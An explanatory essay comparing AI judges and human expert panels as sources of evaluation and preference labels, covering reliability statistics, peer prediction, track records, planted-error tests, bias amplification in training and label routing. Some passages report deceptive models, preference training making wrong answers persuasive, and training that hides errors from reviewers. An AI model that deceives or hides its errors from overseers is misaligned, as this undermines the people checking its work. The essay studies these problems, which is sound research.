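Repeating a question measures only how much a judge's verdicts vary by chance, because a judge can repeat its mistakes as reliably as its correct answers. For example, a judge that always picks the first output gives the same verdict every time if the order stays the same, but it is right half the time.

An AI judge can give nearly the same scores every time and still agree poorly with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small models that run on local hardware score 300 answers three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score each time for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score from nine people were only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA-3-8B also scored answers 23 points too high on average, on a 0 to 100 scale. The nine people's scores had an average correlation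 of 0.967 with each other, so human inconsistency can't explain the difference. These judges are old and weak, and stronger ones should agree with people more, but a developer couldn't tell from high repeatability which kind they had.

Statistics from educational testing can mislead in a similar way. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, or KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a yes-or-no checklist separate good answers from poor ones. For a checklist of $K$ items with an average correlation $\bar r$ between them, it is roughly

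$$\frac{K\bar r}{1+(K-1)\bar r}$$

The KR-20 formula has no term for the judge's accuracy. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, built short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for the error-free ones, so a developer who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have rated a perfect judge just as poorly.

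In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 for the same judge error rate, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 is useful for checking whether a checklist ranks answers consistently. To learn about the judge, Zhu compared its verdicts with the correct ones and found that it accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected only 0.1% of those present. A developer could respond by tightening the instructions about what counts as a match.

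### Screening judges before experts see anything

Even without accuracy estimates, a developer can remove clearly unsuitable judges before paying for expert labels. DeShong and colleagues proposed a six-stage process for doing this and tried the first five stages on their dental hygiene coach. They decided what a judge could sensibly score, then checked for missing, duplicated or constant scores. Next, they compared three local judges with two commercial ones, tested for family preference, and checked whether the choice between two versions of the coach depended on the judge. In the sixth stage, not yet carried out, experts would grade the answers without seeing the judges' scores.

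The comparison with commercial judges works like a human reference level, but with models instead of people. A local judge passes a criterion if its agreement with the commercial judges is statistically indistinguishable from their agreement with each other. It remains a candidate if it passes at least four of the seven criteria, and two of the three local judges passed six. Having less data makes it easier to pass, because wide margins of error can hide a real difference. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that failing to detect a difference doesn't show that the judges are equivalent.

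The rule also assumes that the commercial judges are worth imitating. If they share a mistake, a local judge that avoids it will look worse. In the screening, one commercial judge flagged invented facts where no other judge did. Those may have been false alarms, or the other judges may have missed real errors, and agreement between judges can't show which.

The audit of raw scores assumes much less and was arguably the most useful part. It showed that one version of the coach had produced cut-off answers, which lowered its scores, and a non-expert could find an error like that.

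### Peer prediction

Peer prediction scores raters by how much their answers help to predict other raters' answers. Economists designed it to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A separate model, which can be small, first estimates the probability of one rater's answer $x_t$ and then estimates it again after seeing another rater's answer $x_s$. The rater who supplied $x_s$ receives

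$$\ln P(x_t \mid x_s) - \ln P(x_t)$$

The score is positive if the answer made the prediction better and negative if it made it worse. An uninformative answer scores about zero.

The two experts agree on 68% of pairs, and the judge agrees with each of them on 74%. Before seeing any answer, the predictor gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each. One expert's label then raises the probability of the matching label from the other expert to 0.68, for an average score of $0.68\ln(0.68/0.5) + 0.32\ln(0.32/0.5)$, or about 0.07. The judge's label has an average score of about 0.12 for predicting either expert, which is higher than the expert's, as in the three-rater calculation.

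The method's main guarantee is that no rater can expect to gain by misreporting when everyone else is honest, if all the raters and the predictor start with the same beliefs about how answers relate to each other. Qiu and colleagues show that this still holds approximately when beliefs differ, if the pool of raters and predictors is large and diverse. The guarantee matters only for raters that respond to the score, such as a model in training. An AI judge that a developer merely prompts has no incentive to change its answers.

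In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used peer prediction scores as rewards to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This recovered most of the model's lost truthfulness, although the predictor had only 135 million parameters. An ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when they were over 100 times the predictor's size. This is promising for catching models that say things they have reason to know are false.

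Peer prediction offers much less protection against honest mistakes. The paediatricians who believed in delaying peanut could predict each other's answers very well. In the example with one expert and two judges, if the judges share mistakes, each judge scores about 0.37 for predicting the other judge and 0.07 for predicting the expert, an average of 0.22. The expert scores 0.07, less than a third of that average, despite being right 90% of the time compared with 72.5% for the judges.

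## Reasons for trusting one source over the other

When an expert and two AI judges disagree, their votes alone don't settle who is right, and the developer often doesn't know the subject well enough to decide. The developer therefore needs other reasons for trusting one side. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) examines the same problem for a layperson, such as a juror, who hears two experts contradict each other. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who know the field, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. A developer can look for all five kinds of evidence about an AI judge as well as about a panel.

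### Arguments

A layperson can rarely check an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises are also specialist claims. Goldman thinks the layperson can still learn something from how two experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, the first probably knows more. Speed and polish are much weaker signs, since a person can be coached in both without knowing the subject.

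A well-written explanation is almost no evidence that an AI judge's label is right, because the judge can defend either verdict fluently. But an AI judge can explain thousands of labels cheaply, while experts often give only the letter of the response they prefer. The developer can then check the parts of the AI judge's explanations that require no expertise, such as whether a guideline mentioned in one exists.

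Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether explanations help people catch errors. Nineteen undergraduates judged whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. Each saw eight answers alone and eight with the model's working. The students judged correctly 83.6% of the time without the working and 80.9% with it. The difference is only four judgements out of 152 in each condition, so the working may have had no effect.

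AI raters that had to answer immediately improved from 55.0% to 84.8% accuracy when they saw the working. However, the team had picked problems that these raters got wrong about half the time without the working, which exaggerates the improvement. AI raters that could reason first reached 85.0% without seeing the working. Explanations seem to help mainly when the rater wouldn't otherwise have worked through the problem.

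Training a model on preference labels may make its explanations more misleading. Zhu and colleagues looked at wrong answers that AI raters had accepted before seeing an explanation. Once shown explanations, the raters rejected 71.7% of these answers when the explanations came from a small model trained only on example answers, and 60.2% after that model had also trained on preference labels. The later version may have made its remaining mistakes on harder questions, but the result fits the team's suggestion that preference training makes wrong answers sound more convincing.

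### Agreement and credentials

Goldman's main argument about agreement is that a second opinion counts only as far as its holder judges independently. Suppose a claim $H$ is as likely to be true as false. If $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts endorsing it, the odds that it is true are

$$\frac{P(H \mid X,Y)}{P(\neg H \mid X,Y)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X,H)}{P(Y \mid X,\neg H)}$$

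If the first expert is right 80% of the time, the first fraction is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and the claim is 80% likely to be true. An independent second expert who agrees and has the same accuracy contributes another factor of 4, which raises the probability to 94%. If the second expert always repeats the first, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. If the second expert copies the first half the time and otherwise judges alone, the factor is $0.9/0.6 = 1.5$ and the probability is 86%.

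The value of a second expert depends on whether they would have noticed a mistake that the first one missed. Goldman says they could do this by reaching the conclusion separately or by testing the first expert's reasons before accepting them. This supports having panel members label items alone before discussing them. It also suggests that discussion doesn't undermine their independence as long as they challenge each other's reasons.

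By this standard, agreement among experts who work separately usually counts for more than agreement among AI models, since the models' errors overlap heavily. But experts can also take their views from others. If a hundred paediatricians had all taken their view of peanuts from the same guideline, their agreement would have added little evidence beyond the guideline itself.

Credentials are one kind of appraisal by people who know the field, and Goldman treats them as another form of agreement. A profession certifies people who have mastered its methods and accept what it regards as basic facts. In 2001, board certification would have been good evidence that a paediatrician was generally competent, but no evidence that the advice to delay introducing peanut was right.

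An AI judge's closest equivalent to a credential is its benchmark results, which may come from a very different task. In the TASTE study, some of the best models on general agentic benchmarks did no better than chance at choosing research proposals. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that the quality of AI judges varies considerably between tasks, and that AI-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviews do. A doctor's medical licence is at least a credential for medicine, so judging the sources by their credentials generally favours the human experts.

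### Interests and biases

An expert's financial interests are often the easiest evidence for an outsider to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Goldman worries more about biases that a whole field shares, because its members will then back each other up.

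Human experts can have ties to a product they rate, as many of the physicians who compared OpenEvidence with other tools did. An AI judge has no financial interest of its own, but it may favour its own outputs or those of models in the same family, and the company that trained it may sell one of the systems being compared.

A developer can measure an AI judge's biases more easily than an expert's. The developer can show the judge the same pair again with the order reversed or the model names changed, while an expert would remember the first showing. With a panel of experts, the developer can instead recruit people whose interests conflict, such as lawyers for employers and lawyers for employees, and hope that their biases partly cancel. Neither source has a clear general advantage on bias, but AI judges have a practical one because a developer has to find a bias before correcting it.

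### Track records

Goldman suggests that past success may be the best evidence a layperson can get of someone's expertise. To use it, the layperson needs some way to know whether the expert's earlier answers were right. Goldman argues that this is possible because a question can be hard to answer now and easy later. For example, only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day can look up and check. Someone who is repeatedly right before the answer is obvious must have some special knowledge or method.

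Track records are most convincing when lucky guesses are unlikely. A doctor who picks the right drug out of thousands gives strong evidence of skill in a single case. A preference label has only two options, so it takes many labels to distinguish skill from luck. If a rater is guessing, its measured accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about 15 percentage points with 45 items and 7 points with 200.

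Outcomes can be noisy too. The earlier formula for agreement between two raters still applies, with the outcome as the second rater. If outcomes favoured the better output 70% of the time, a rater who is right 80% of the time would appear to be right only 62% of the time. Noisy outcomes therefore make good raters look mediocre, although with enough items they still rank the raters correctly.

#### Predicting which research idea will work

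Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) directly compared how well experts and AI predict later outcomes in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They took pairs of competing methods from AI conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and asked which method had won on most of the paper's benchmarks. Their system combined a search tool for earlier papers with a version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 past pairs. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

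The team also recruited 25 researchers in language processing to judge 45 pairs. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The experts reached 60.0% when the team counted only the most accurate researcher on each topic, whom it could identify only after seeing the results.

Forty-five pairs are too few to establish that the system is better. If the two sources' errors were unrelated, the 15-point gap would have a margin of error of about 20 points. The comparison still gives a reason to doubt the experts, who as a group showed no sign of predictive skill on these pairs.

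The researchers also agreed with each other less than their 75.1% agreement rate suggests. That is how often they matched their group's majority, and Wen and colleagues compare it to reviewers' agreement on conference papers. But the majority includes the researcher's own vote. Five people flipping coins would match their group's majority 69% of the time, so the researchers may have been mostly guessing.

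The AI system's success came from training on outcomes. It was right 77% of the time on the full test set, while GPT-4.1 with the search tool but no such training scored 51.9%. When the team trained GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning instead of on outcomes alone, it scored about 48%. A developer therefore can't assume that an ordinary AI judge has the same skill just because it uses the same model.

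However, the untrained models may have been better than these scores suggest, because Wen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and marked a model wrong if its verdict changed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule. If GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on a quarter of pairs, for example, it would have been right on 69% of the others.

A system could also score well by learning to recognise the new method, because published papers usually report that their own new method won. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy barely depended on whether the newer idea had won. They also tested 289 other features that might indicate the winner, such as more elaborate mathematics. Average accuracy was 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it pointed to the loser, so the system relied partly on such features.

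*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) reports a similar result with a much smaller model. After training on about 10,600 pairs from public leaderboards, a model with 8 billion parameters predicted the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. This suggests that experience of outcomes matters more than general ability, and researchers get that experience slowly because each experiment can take months.

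#### Expert scores before and after the work

Si and colleagues also collected experts' predictions in their study of 43 research ideas. Reviewers scored each idea as a proposal, and reviewers from a similar population scored it again after someone had carried it out. If experts can recognise promising ideas, those that scored higher as proposals should also tend to score higher once carried out.

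| Correlation between scores before and after | AI-written ideas (24) | Human-written ideas (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

None of these correlations is clearly different from zero. With so few ideas, a correlation would have to reach about 0.40 in the first column or 0.46 in the second to be statistically significant. Disagreement among reviewers also lowers the correlations, even if the reviewers have some skill. The data are consistent with experts having either no ability to predict success or a modest one.

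On average, reviewers overrated the AI-written ideas far more than the human-written ones. In comments on the proposals, some reviewers had assumed that the experiments would succeed. Six of the AI-written proposals also promised impressive evaluations by native speakers or specialists, but the people carrying out the work used automatic evaluations instead. Leaving out those six ideas didn't remove the gap.

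Wen and colleagues tested whether their system could predict if ideas from the same project would beat an existing method. It was right on 21 of 33 ideas (63.6%), with a margin of error of about 16 points. This is encouraging because the ideas were unpublished, but a system that always predicted that the new idea would lose might have done well too.

The outcome used to test raters can matter as much as the choice of rater. In *TastyBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly at predicting how quickly 38 papers on reinforcement learning would gather citations. *TastyBench* calls citations a flawed measure, since they may reflect authors' prestige or computing budget, and it has no human results for comparison. Poor citation predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot recognise good research.

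### From checkable to uncheckable work

A source's track record on checkable items is a reason to trust its preference labels only if its skill carries over to items that nobody can check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why this is difficult to establish. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which have no clear standard of success. People can judge some fuzzy tasks reliably, but their judgement is consistently flawed on others, which the team calls hard to supervise.

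For example, someone might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will then be good at designing new ones. To check whether the skill carried over, they would need a reliable way to judge the new tests, which they lacked in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues also reject the argument that models' good writing proves that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to fuzzy ones. People judge writing fairly reliably, so the models could have learned to write well from human feedback.

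A rater's skill seems most likely to carry over from one kind of item to another when both require the same judgement. A rater who has predicted experiments well should be useful when two research proposals differ in how likely they are to work, which was a common cause of disagreement in the TASTE study. That record would help much less in weighing novelty against importance. Experts have the same limitation. For example, a surgeon who predicts complications accurately has no special authority on how much risk a patient should accept.

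A developer can partly test this by collecting raters' records on two kinds of checkable item. If the raters who do best on one kind aren't the ones who do best on the other, there is little reason to expect either record to extend to uncheckable items. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that specialists can check but other people can't, and research finished after a model's training data ended. The human raters must not know the results of that research either.

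### Planted errors

Outcomes may take years, but a developer can test a rater at any time by planting a known flaw in an output and seeing whether the rater notices it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with medical answers in *When Rubrics Fail*. They defined 13 kinds of error, including wrong doses, missed contraindications and invented evidence. One model wrote the original answers and another inserted a single error, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. AI graders then marked both versions against the rubrics of HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks.

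The most common result on all three benchmarks was that both versions received the same score. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred made no difference. Farrow and colleagues summarise each benchmark with a figure called the paired AUROC. If $W$ is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher and $T$ is the share of ties,

$$\text{AUROC} = W + \frac{T}{2}$$

A rater that notices every error scores 1, and one that notices none scores 0.5. HealthBench had the best result, at 0.599, which means the share of pairs the original won was about 20 percentage points higher than the share it lost.

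The missed errors seem to be due more to the rubrics than to the graders. A criterion can catch a wrong dose only if its author thought to mention the dose, and other graders produced similar results. HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question compared with about 11 in HealthBench, detected errors hardly better than chance. A physician who marked strictly by the same criteria would presumably miss many of the same errors. The study therefore casts more doubt on rubrics than on AI judges that compare two answers without a rubric, a method it didn't test.

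Searching for evidence on each claim found many of the missed errors. The search flagged the planted error in about 78% of 380 pairs with tied scores. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers, some of which may have contained real errors.

Twelve clinical reviewers judged whether the planted errors mattered, with two reviewers for each of 117 pairs. In 80.3% of ratings, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of pairs, about what chance would produce when four in five ratings are "yes". Most of the disagreement concerned four kinds of error, including overconfidence and invented evidence. Agreement on the other kinds was 84%. Reviewers strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds mattered, but these were among the errors the rubrics detected worst.

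Farrow and colleagues call clinical review the gold standard, but their reviewers rated the importance of errors and didn't have to find them. A developer choosing between a panel and an AI judge should test both on the same planted errors, and include clean outputs to count false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs contain a serious error. A rater that flags 90% of the bad outputs and 60% of the good ones flags 630 in total, and 14% of those flags are correct. A rater that flags 70% of the bad outputs and 5% of the good ones flags 115, and 61% of those flags are correct. The second rater misses 20 more errors but would be far more useful to anyone with limited time to check the flagged outputs.

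### Random mistakes and consistent bias

The kind of mistakes a rater makes matters as well as how many, especially when the labels will train a reward model. As the Bradley–Terry formula showed, random mistakes largely cancel out over many labels, but a consistent bias does not, and training can make it much worse.

Suppose a model usually gives medical advice that admits where the evidence is weak, but 10% of its answers present the same advice as settled. The candid answers are better. In the training data, 10% of pairs compare a candid answer with an overconfident one, and the rest differ in other ways. Experts choose the better answer 70% of the time on all pairs. An AI judge prefers the overconfident answer in 70% of the pairs that differ in candour, but chooses the better answer in 90% of the other pairs.

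With enough labels, the reward model learns a difference of $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, between candid and overconfident answers. The experts' labels put the candid answer ahead, and the judge's put the overconfident one ahead. Developers usually then train the model to earn high rewards while penalising it for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty, the best solution changes the odds of an overconfident answer as follows:

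$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times e^{(r_{\text{overconfident}} - r_{\text{candid}})/\beta}$$

The odds start at 1 to 9. With $\beta = 0.2$, training multiplies or divides them by about 69.

| | Expert labels | AI judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the answers differ in candour | 70% | 30% |
| Correct on other pairs | 70% | 90% |
| Correct overall | 70% | 84% |
| Overconfident answers before training | 10% | 10% |
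| Overconfident answers after training | 0.2% | 88% |

The judge's labels are more accurate overall, but they produce a model that is nearly always overconfident. Training moves the model towards whatever the reward model overrates, so a flaw that affected a tenth of the answers before training affects most of them afterwards. The judge's labels might well produce the better model in other respects, since they separate good answers from bad ones more sharply.

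If the experts were the ones who favoured overconfident advice, the results would be reversed. The reviewers who overrated AI-written ideas showed that experts can have consistent biases. A system trained on their scores might have learned to write proposals that sounded exciting but then failed. The developer should therefore look at what a rater's mistakes have in common as well as how many there are. A rater with a 15% error rate and no obvious pattern may be safer than one with a 5% error rate whose mistakes all favour the same flaw.

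Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute warn that training can also hide errors from the people who check an AI system's work. They discuss plans to have AI systems research how to make later AI systems safe. If training rewards work that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be ones people don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model what the test is for. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that research could pass extensive human review and still be badly wrong, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

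This argument is mostly about future systems, and the team acknowledges that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. But it already affects how a developer should interpret expert labels. If a panel finds fewer faults in each new version of a model, the model may have improved or its faults may have become harder to see. Planting the same errors in each version would show whether the panel still catches them, but not whether it notices the kinds of errors that training has made harder to see.

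### Who should set the standard

There is a strong argument for treating experts as the standard when the goal is their approval, as it is for the law firm that needs memos its partners would sign, because the labels are meant to express their judgement. Even then, the standard should be the partners' considered opinion, which a hurried label may not reflect. An AI judge could occasionally predict what a partner would say after an hour's thought better than the partner's own two-minute answer does.

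Others think AI judges could become better than experts because they are consistent and have read far more than any person. Wen and colleagues argue that a model can learn from many papers what a researcher learns slowly from experience, and their results offer some support. But their untrained models had also read widely and still did poorly under the study's scoring rule, so reading doesn't seem to be enough. A model may also have repeatedly read the same mistaken guidelines as the experts.

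The third position is that neither source deserves trust by default. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues against trusting experts by default, citing evidence that their judgements under uncertainty are hardly more likely to be true than novices'. He adds that experts have much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. The argument seems too pessimistic about work with quick feedback, where a mechanic or doctor can see whether a repair or treatment worked. It is more convincing for predictions like those in the studies by Wen and Si, where experts rarely learn how the options they rejected would have turned out.

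If neither source deserves trust by default, someone has to assess both for each task. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that assessing experts' reliability often won't lead laypeople to a better-justified view. This is a serious objection for a juror, who has to rely on what the two sides present and, as Goldman says, can't collect the witnesses' track records. A developer can do more, such as planting errors to see whether a source catches them, or recording its predictions and checking them against later results.

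On current evidence, the third position is the most reasonable starting point when labels are meant to track merit or outcomes. The case for experts is still stronger when labels are meant to record what experts want. Many projects need both kinds of label. For example, a hospital may want its discharge letters to be written in a style its doctors like and to state every dose correctly.

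## Dividing the labelling between experts and AI judges

A developer who has both an expert panel and an AI judge can combine them by routing or by correction. Routing sends each item to the source that will probably label it better. With correction, the judge labels everything, and experts label a random sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is. Routing improves individual labels, which matters most for training, while correction improves an overall estimate such as a win rate but leaves the judge's individual labels unchanged.

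### Routing items to people or to a judge

Expert labels help most on the pairs where experts have the largest advantage over the judge, and the judge's uncertainty alone doesn't reveal which pairs those are. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs and a budget for 200 expert labels, and that the judge is right on 80% of the pairs while experts would be right on 90%. If experts label 200 random pairs and the judge labels the rest, 82% of the labels will be right. If experts instead label 200 pairs that the judge gets right only half the time, and they are right on 85% of those, overall accuracy rises to 87%. But pairs that are hard for a judge are often hard for people too. If experts are right on only 55% of those 200 pairs, overall accuracy is 81%, which is worse than with random pairs.

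In 2025, Miranda and co-workers proposed hybrid preference routing (HyPER), a method for dividing comparisons between people and an AI judge. As *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes it, HyPER starts with candidate mixtures of human and AI labels, predicts how well a reward model trained on each mixture would perform, and uses the predictions to choose where to send each comparison. Training a reward model on every mixture would be impossible, because even 20 types of comparison, each going to people or to the judge, give $2^{20}$ mixtures, or just over a million.

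HyPER sends a comparison to people only if doing so should produce a better reward model, so it doesn't need to establish which labels are correct. Miranda and co-workers tested the reward models directly and used them to pick the best of several responses. They left open whether the benefit carries over to models trained with direct preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

The weak point is the score used to tune the router. A reward model's score depends on a set of pairs for which someone has already chosen the better output, so tuning a router to raise that score helps only if those choices are right and the score reflects the developer's own task. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and seven newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, results on the other benchmarks sometimes improved, sometimes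 got worse and sometimes stayed the same. For specialist work, a developer would have to tune the router on expert-labelled pairs and test it on separate expert-labelled pairs, so routing would still need a trusted source of labels.

#### Looking for the judge's mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, use a reward model to find labels that the judge probably got wrong. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the reward model learns from those labels. For each pair, the team then calculates

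$$\Delta = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

where "chosen" is the output that GPT-4o preferred. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern of the others. If the difference is negative, the reward model prefers the other output even though it learned from this label, so the label is suspect. The team reverses the most negative labels automatically and gives people the next most suspect ones. A new reward model then learns from the human labels, each counted four times, and from the GPT-4o labels that look safest. The cycle repeats several times.

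On 161,000 comparisons of assistant replies, human labels for 6% of the pairs raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On 93,000 pairs of summaries, human labels for 7% raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%. For the replies, choosing pairs this way raised accuracy about 16 times as much per human label as choosing them at random, and for the summaries about five times as much.

Savings will probably be smaller with real expert panels. Xu and colleagues looked up existing human labels instead of collecting new ones. Before doing so, they trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that contradicted its predictions, 25% of the labels for replies and 20% for summaries. The changes probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced, since training on the altered labels produced a better assistant. But they also made the labels easier for another reward model to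 predict. And 6% of 161,000 pairs is still about 9,700 labels, more than most expert panels could supply.

The method also misses biases that the judge applies consistently, such as a preference for longer outputs, because the reward model learns them too and the wrong labels look safe. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a sample of the safest-looking labels. The sample is less than 0.1% of the data, which for the replies is at most about 160 pairs. A bias that affected 3% of pairs would appear about five times in a sample that size and could easily be mistaken for ordinary disagreement.

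Other methods have similar limits. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), in most projects that combine people and models, the model labels everything and items with low confidence scores go to people. *ACT as Human* (2025) uses a second model to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong, and people check the most likely errors until the budget runs out. Since models' errors overlap heavily, the second model may confidently accept the first one's mistakes. *JABER* (2026) points out that research on routing hasn't dealt directly with checking labels when people and AI share a persistent bias.

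*CropReward* (2026) uses agreement between models more cautiously. Five models compared 106,995 pairs of cropped photographs, and their agreement determined only how many people labelled each pair. People supplied every final label without seeing the models' votes. Having people label every pair costs more than accepting the models' unanimous verdicts, but Kohli's unanimous juries were wrong 9% of the time.

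#### What people need when an item reaches them

Experts should label an item before they see the judge's verdict. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites research in which annotators who saw a model's label became more confident but no faster, and tended to defer to the model.

People also need the right information and tools. In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, human checking of training data raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points when the checkers saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good response required, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and AI assistants. The checkers still had to make the final judgement themselves. In a separate experiment, filtering the data with AI judges alone added 0.1 points, while human filtering added 2.3. These results come from a single round of data collection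 with older judges, so the sizes of the gains may not carry over.

Whether questions should go to a human or an AI by default also depends on who the human raters are. The routing prompt in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) sends questions to an AI unless they match a few narrow patterns, because the human raters are lay people and the AI outperforms them on most items. A developer whose raters are specialists might reasonably send questions to them by default.

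A single AI estimate can also be better than one person's label when the goal is to learn what a group thinks. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) gives the condition

$$b^2 + V_J < V_G$$

where $b$ is the judge's bias, $V_J$ is the variance of its estimates and $V_G$ is the variance of opinion within the group. In its experiments, one AI estimate was about as good as the average of three to five people's labels. But the condition is easy to meet when a group is divided. If 70% of experts prefer output A, one expert's label has an average squared error of 0.21 as an estimate of that share. A judge that answered "50%" for every pair would have a squared error of only 0.04 here, about as good as averaging five experts, without knowing anything about the outputs.

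### Correcting the judge's average error

For correction, nobody has to predict which labels are wrong. The judge labels a large set of $N$ pairs. Experts label $n$ further pairs drawn at random from the same source, and the judge labels those too. The developer then adjusts the judge's result on the large set by its average error on the small one:

$$\hat\theta = \bar J_N + (\bar E_n - \bar J_n)$$

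$\bar J_N$ is the share of the large set on which the judge prefers system A, and $\bar E_n$ and $\bar J_n$ are the experts' and the judge's shares on the small set. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the judge prefers A on 62% of 5,000 pairs. Experts label 300 more pairs and prefer A on 55% of them, while the judge again prefers A on 62%. The corrected win rate is $62 + (55 - 62) = 55\%$. The experts and the judge disagree on 25% of the 300 pairs, but many of those disagreements cancel out, so the judge overestimates A's win rate by 7 points.

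The variance of the estimate is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\text{Var}(J)}{N} + \frac{\text{Var}(E-J)}{n}$$

Here $\text{Var}(J) = 0.62 \times 0.38 \approx 0.236$ and $\text{Var}(E-J) = 0.25 - 0.07^2 \approx 0.245$. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.236/5000 + 0.245/300}$, or about 2.9 percentage points. The 300 expert labels alone also give 55%, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45/300}$, or about 2.9 points, so the judge's 5,000 labels did not make the estimate more precise. Without correction, the judge's 62% has a standard error of only 0.7 points, but it is 7 points away from the experts' figure.

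The plain method fails to help because it relies too heavily on a judge that often disagrees with the experts. A weighted version works better:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar E_n + \lambda(\bar J_N - \bar J_n)$$

This formula starts from the experts' result and uses the judge only to check whether the 300 pairs were typical. If the judge had preferred A on 65% of them, compared with 62% of the large set, the sample would probably have favoured A slightly, and the formula would lower the estimate. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain method, and setting $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. The best value of $\lambda$ in this example is about 0.48.

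With the best weight, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(E)\left[\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N+n}\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the experts' and the judge's labels. The judge can account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variation in expert labels, and only more expert labels can reduce the uncertainty from the rest. Here $\rho^2$ is about 0.24, so the standard error is 2.5 points. The 300 expert labels are now worth about 390. Even with unlimited AI labels, they would be worth only about 396.

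The developer can also use this formula to divide a budget. If an expert label costs $c_E$ and an AI label costs $c_J$, the best number of AI labels per expert label is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}\times\frac{c_E}{c_J}}$$

When $\rho^2 = 0.25$, an expert label costs \$17 and an AI label costs one cent, the best ratio is about 24 AI labels per expert label. If the ratio is higher than that, the developer should spend more on experts.

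Correction requires the sample to be random, but it doesn't require a theory of how the judge makes mistakes. Zhang and Martinez therefore note that correction needs fewer assumptions than their own model of judge errors when the goal is to estimate an overall rate. It does treat the experts' labels as correct, even where the experts share a mistake.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no unbiased method can do better than the weighted one when the labels are yes-or-no and the experts label a random sample. At best, it multiplies the value of the expert labels by

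$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

If experts and the judge each prefer A about half the time, $\rho$ is twice their agreement rate minus one. The table shows the most that 300 expert labels could then be worth.

| Judge's agreement with experts | Multiplier | Value of 300 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.04 | 313 |
| 70% | 1.19 | 357 |
| 75% | 1.33 | 400 |
| 80% | 1.56 | 469 |
| 85% | 1.96 | 588 |
| 90% | 2.78 | 833 |

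The judge therefore has to agree with the experts about 85% of the time before correction halves the number of expert labels needed. Few judges will reach that rate on tasks where specialists agree with each other only about 75% of the time.

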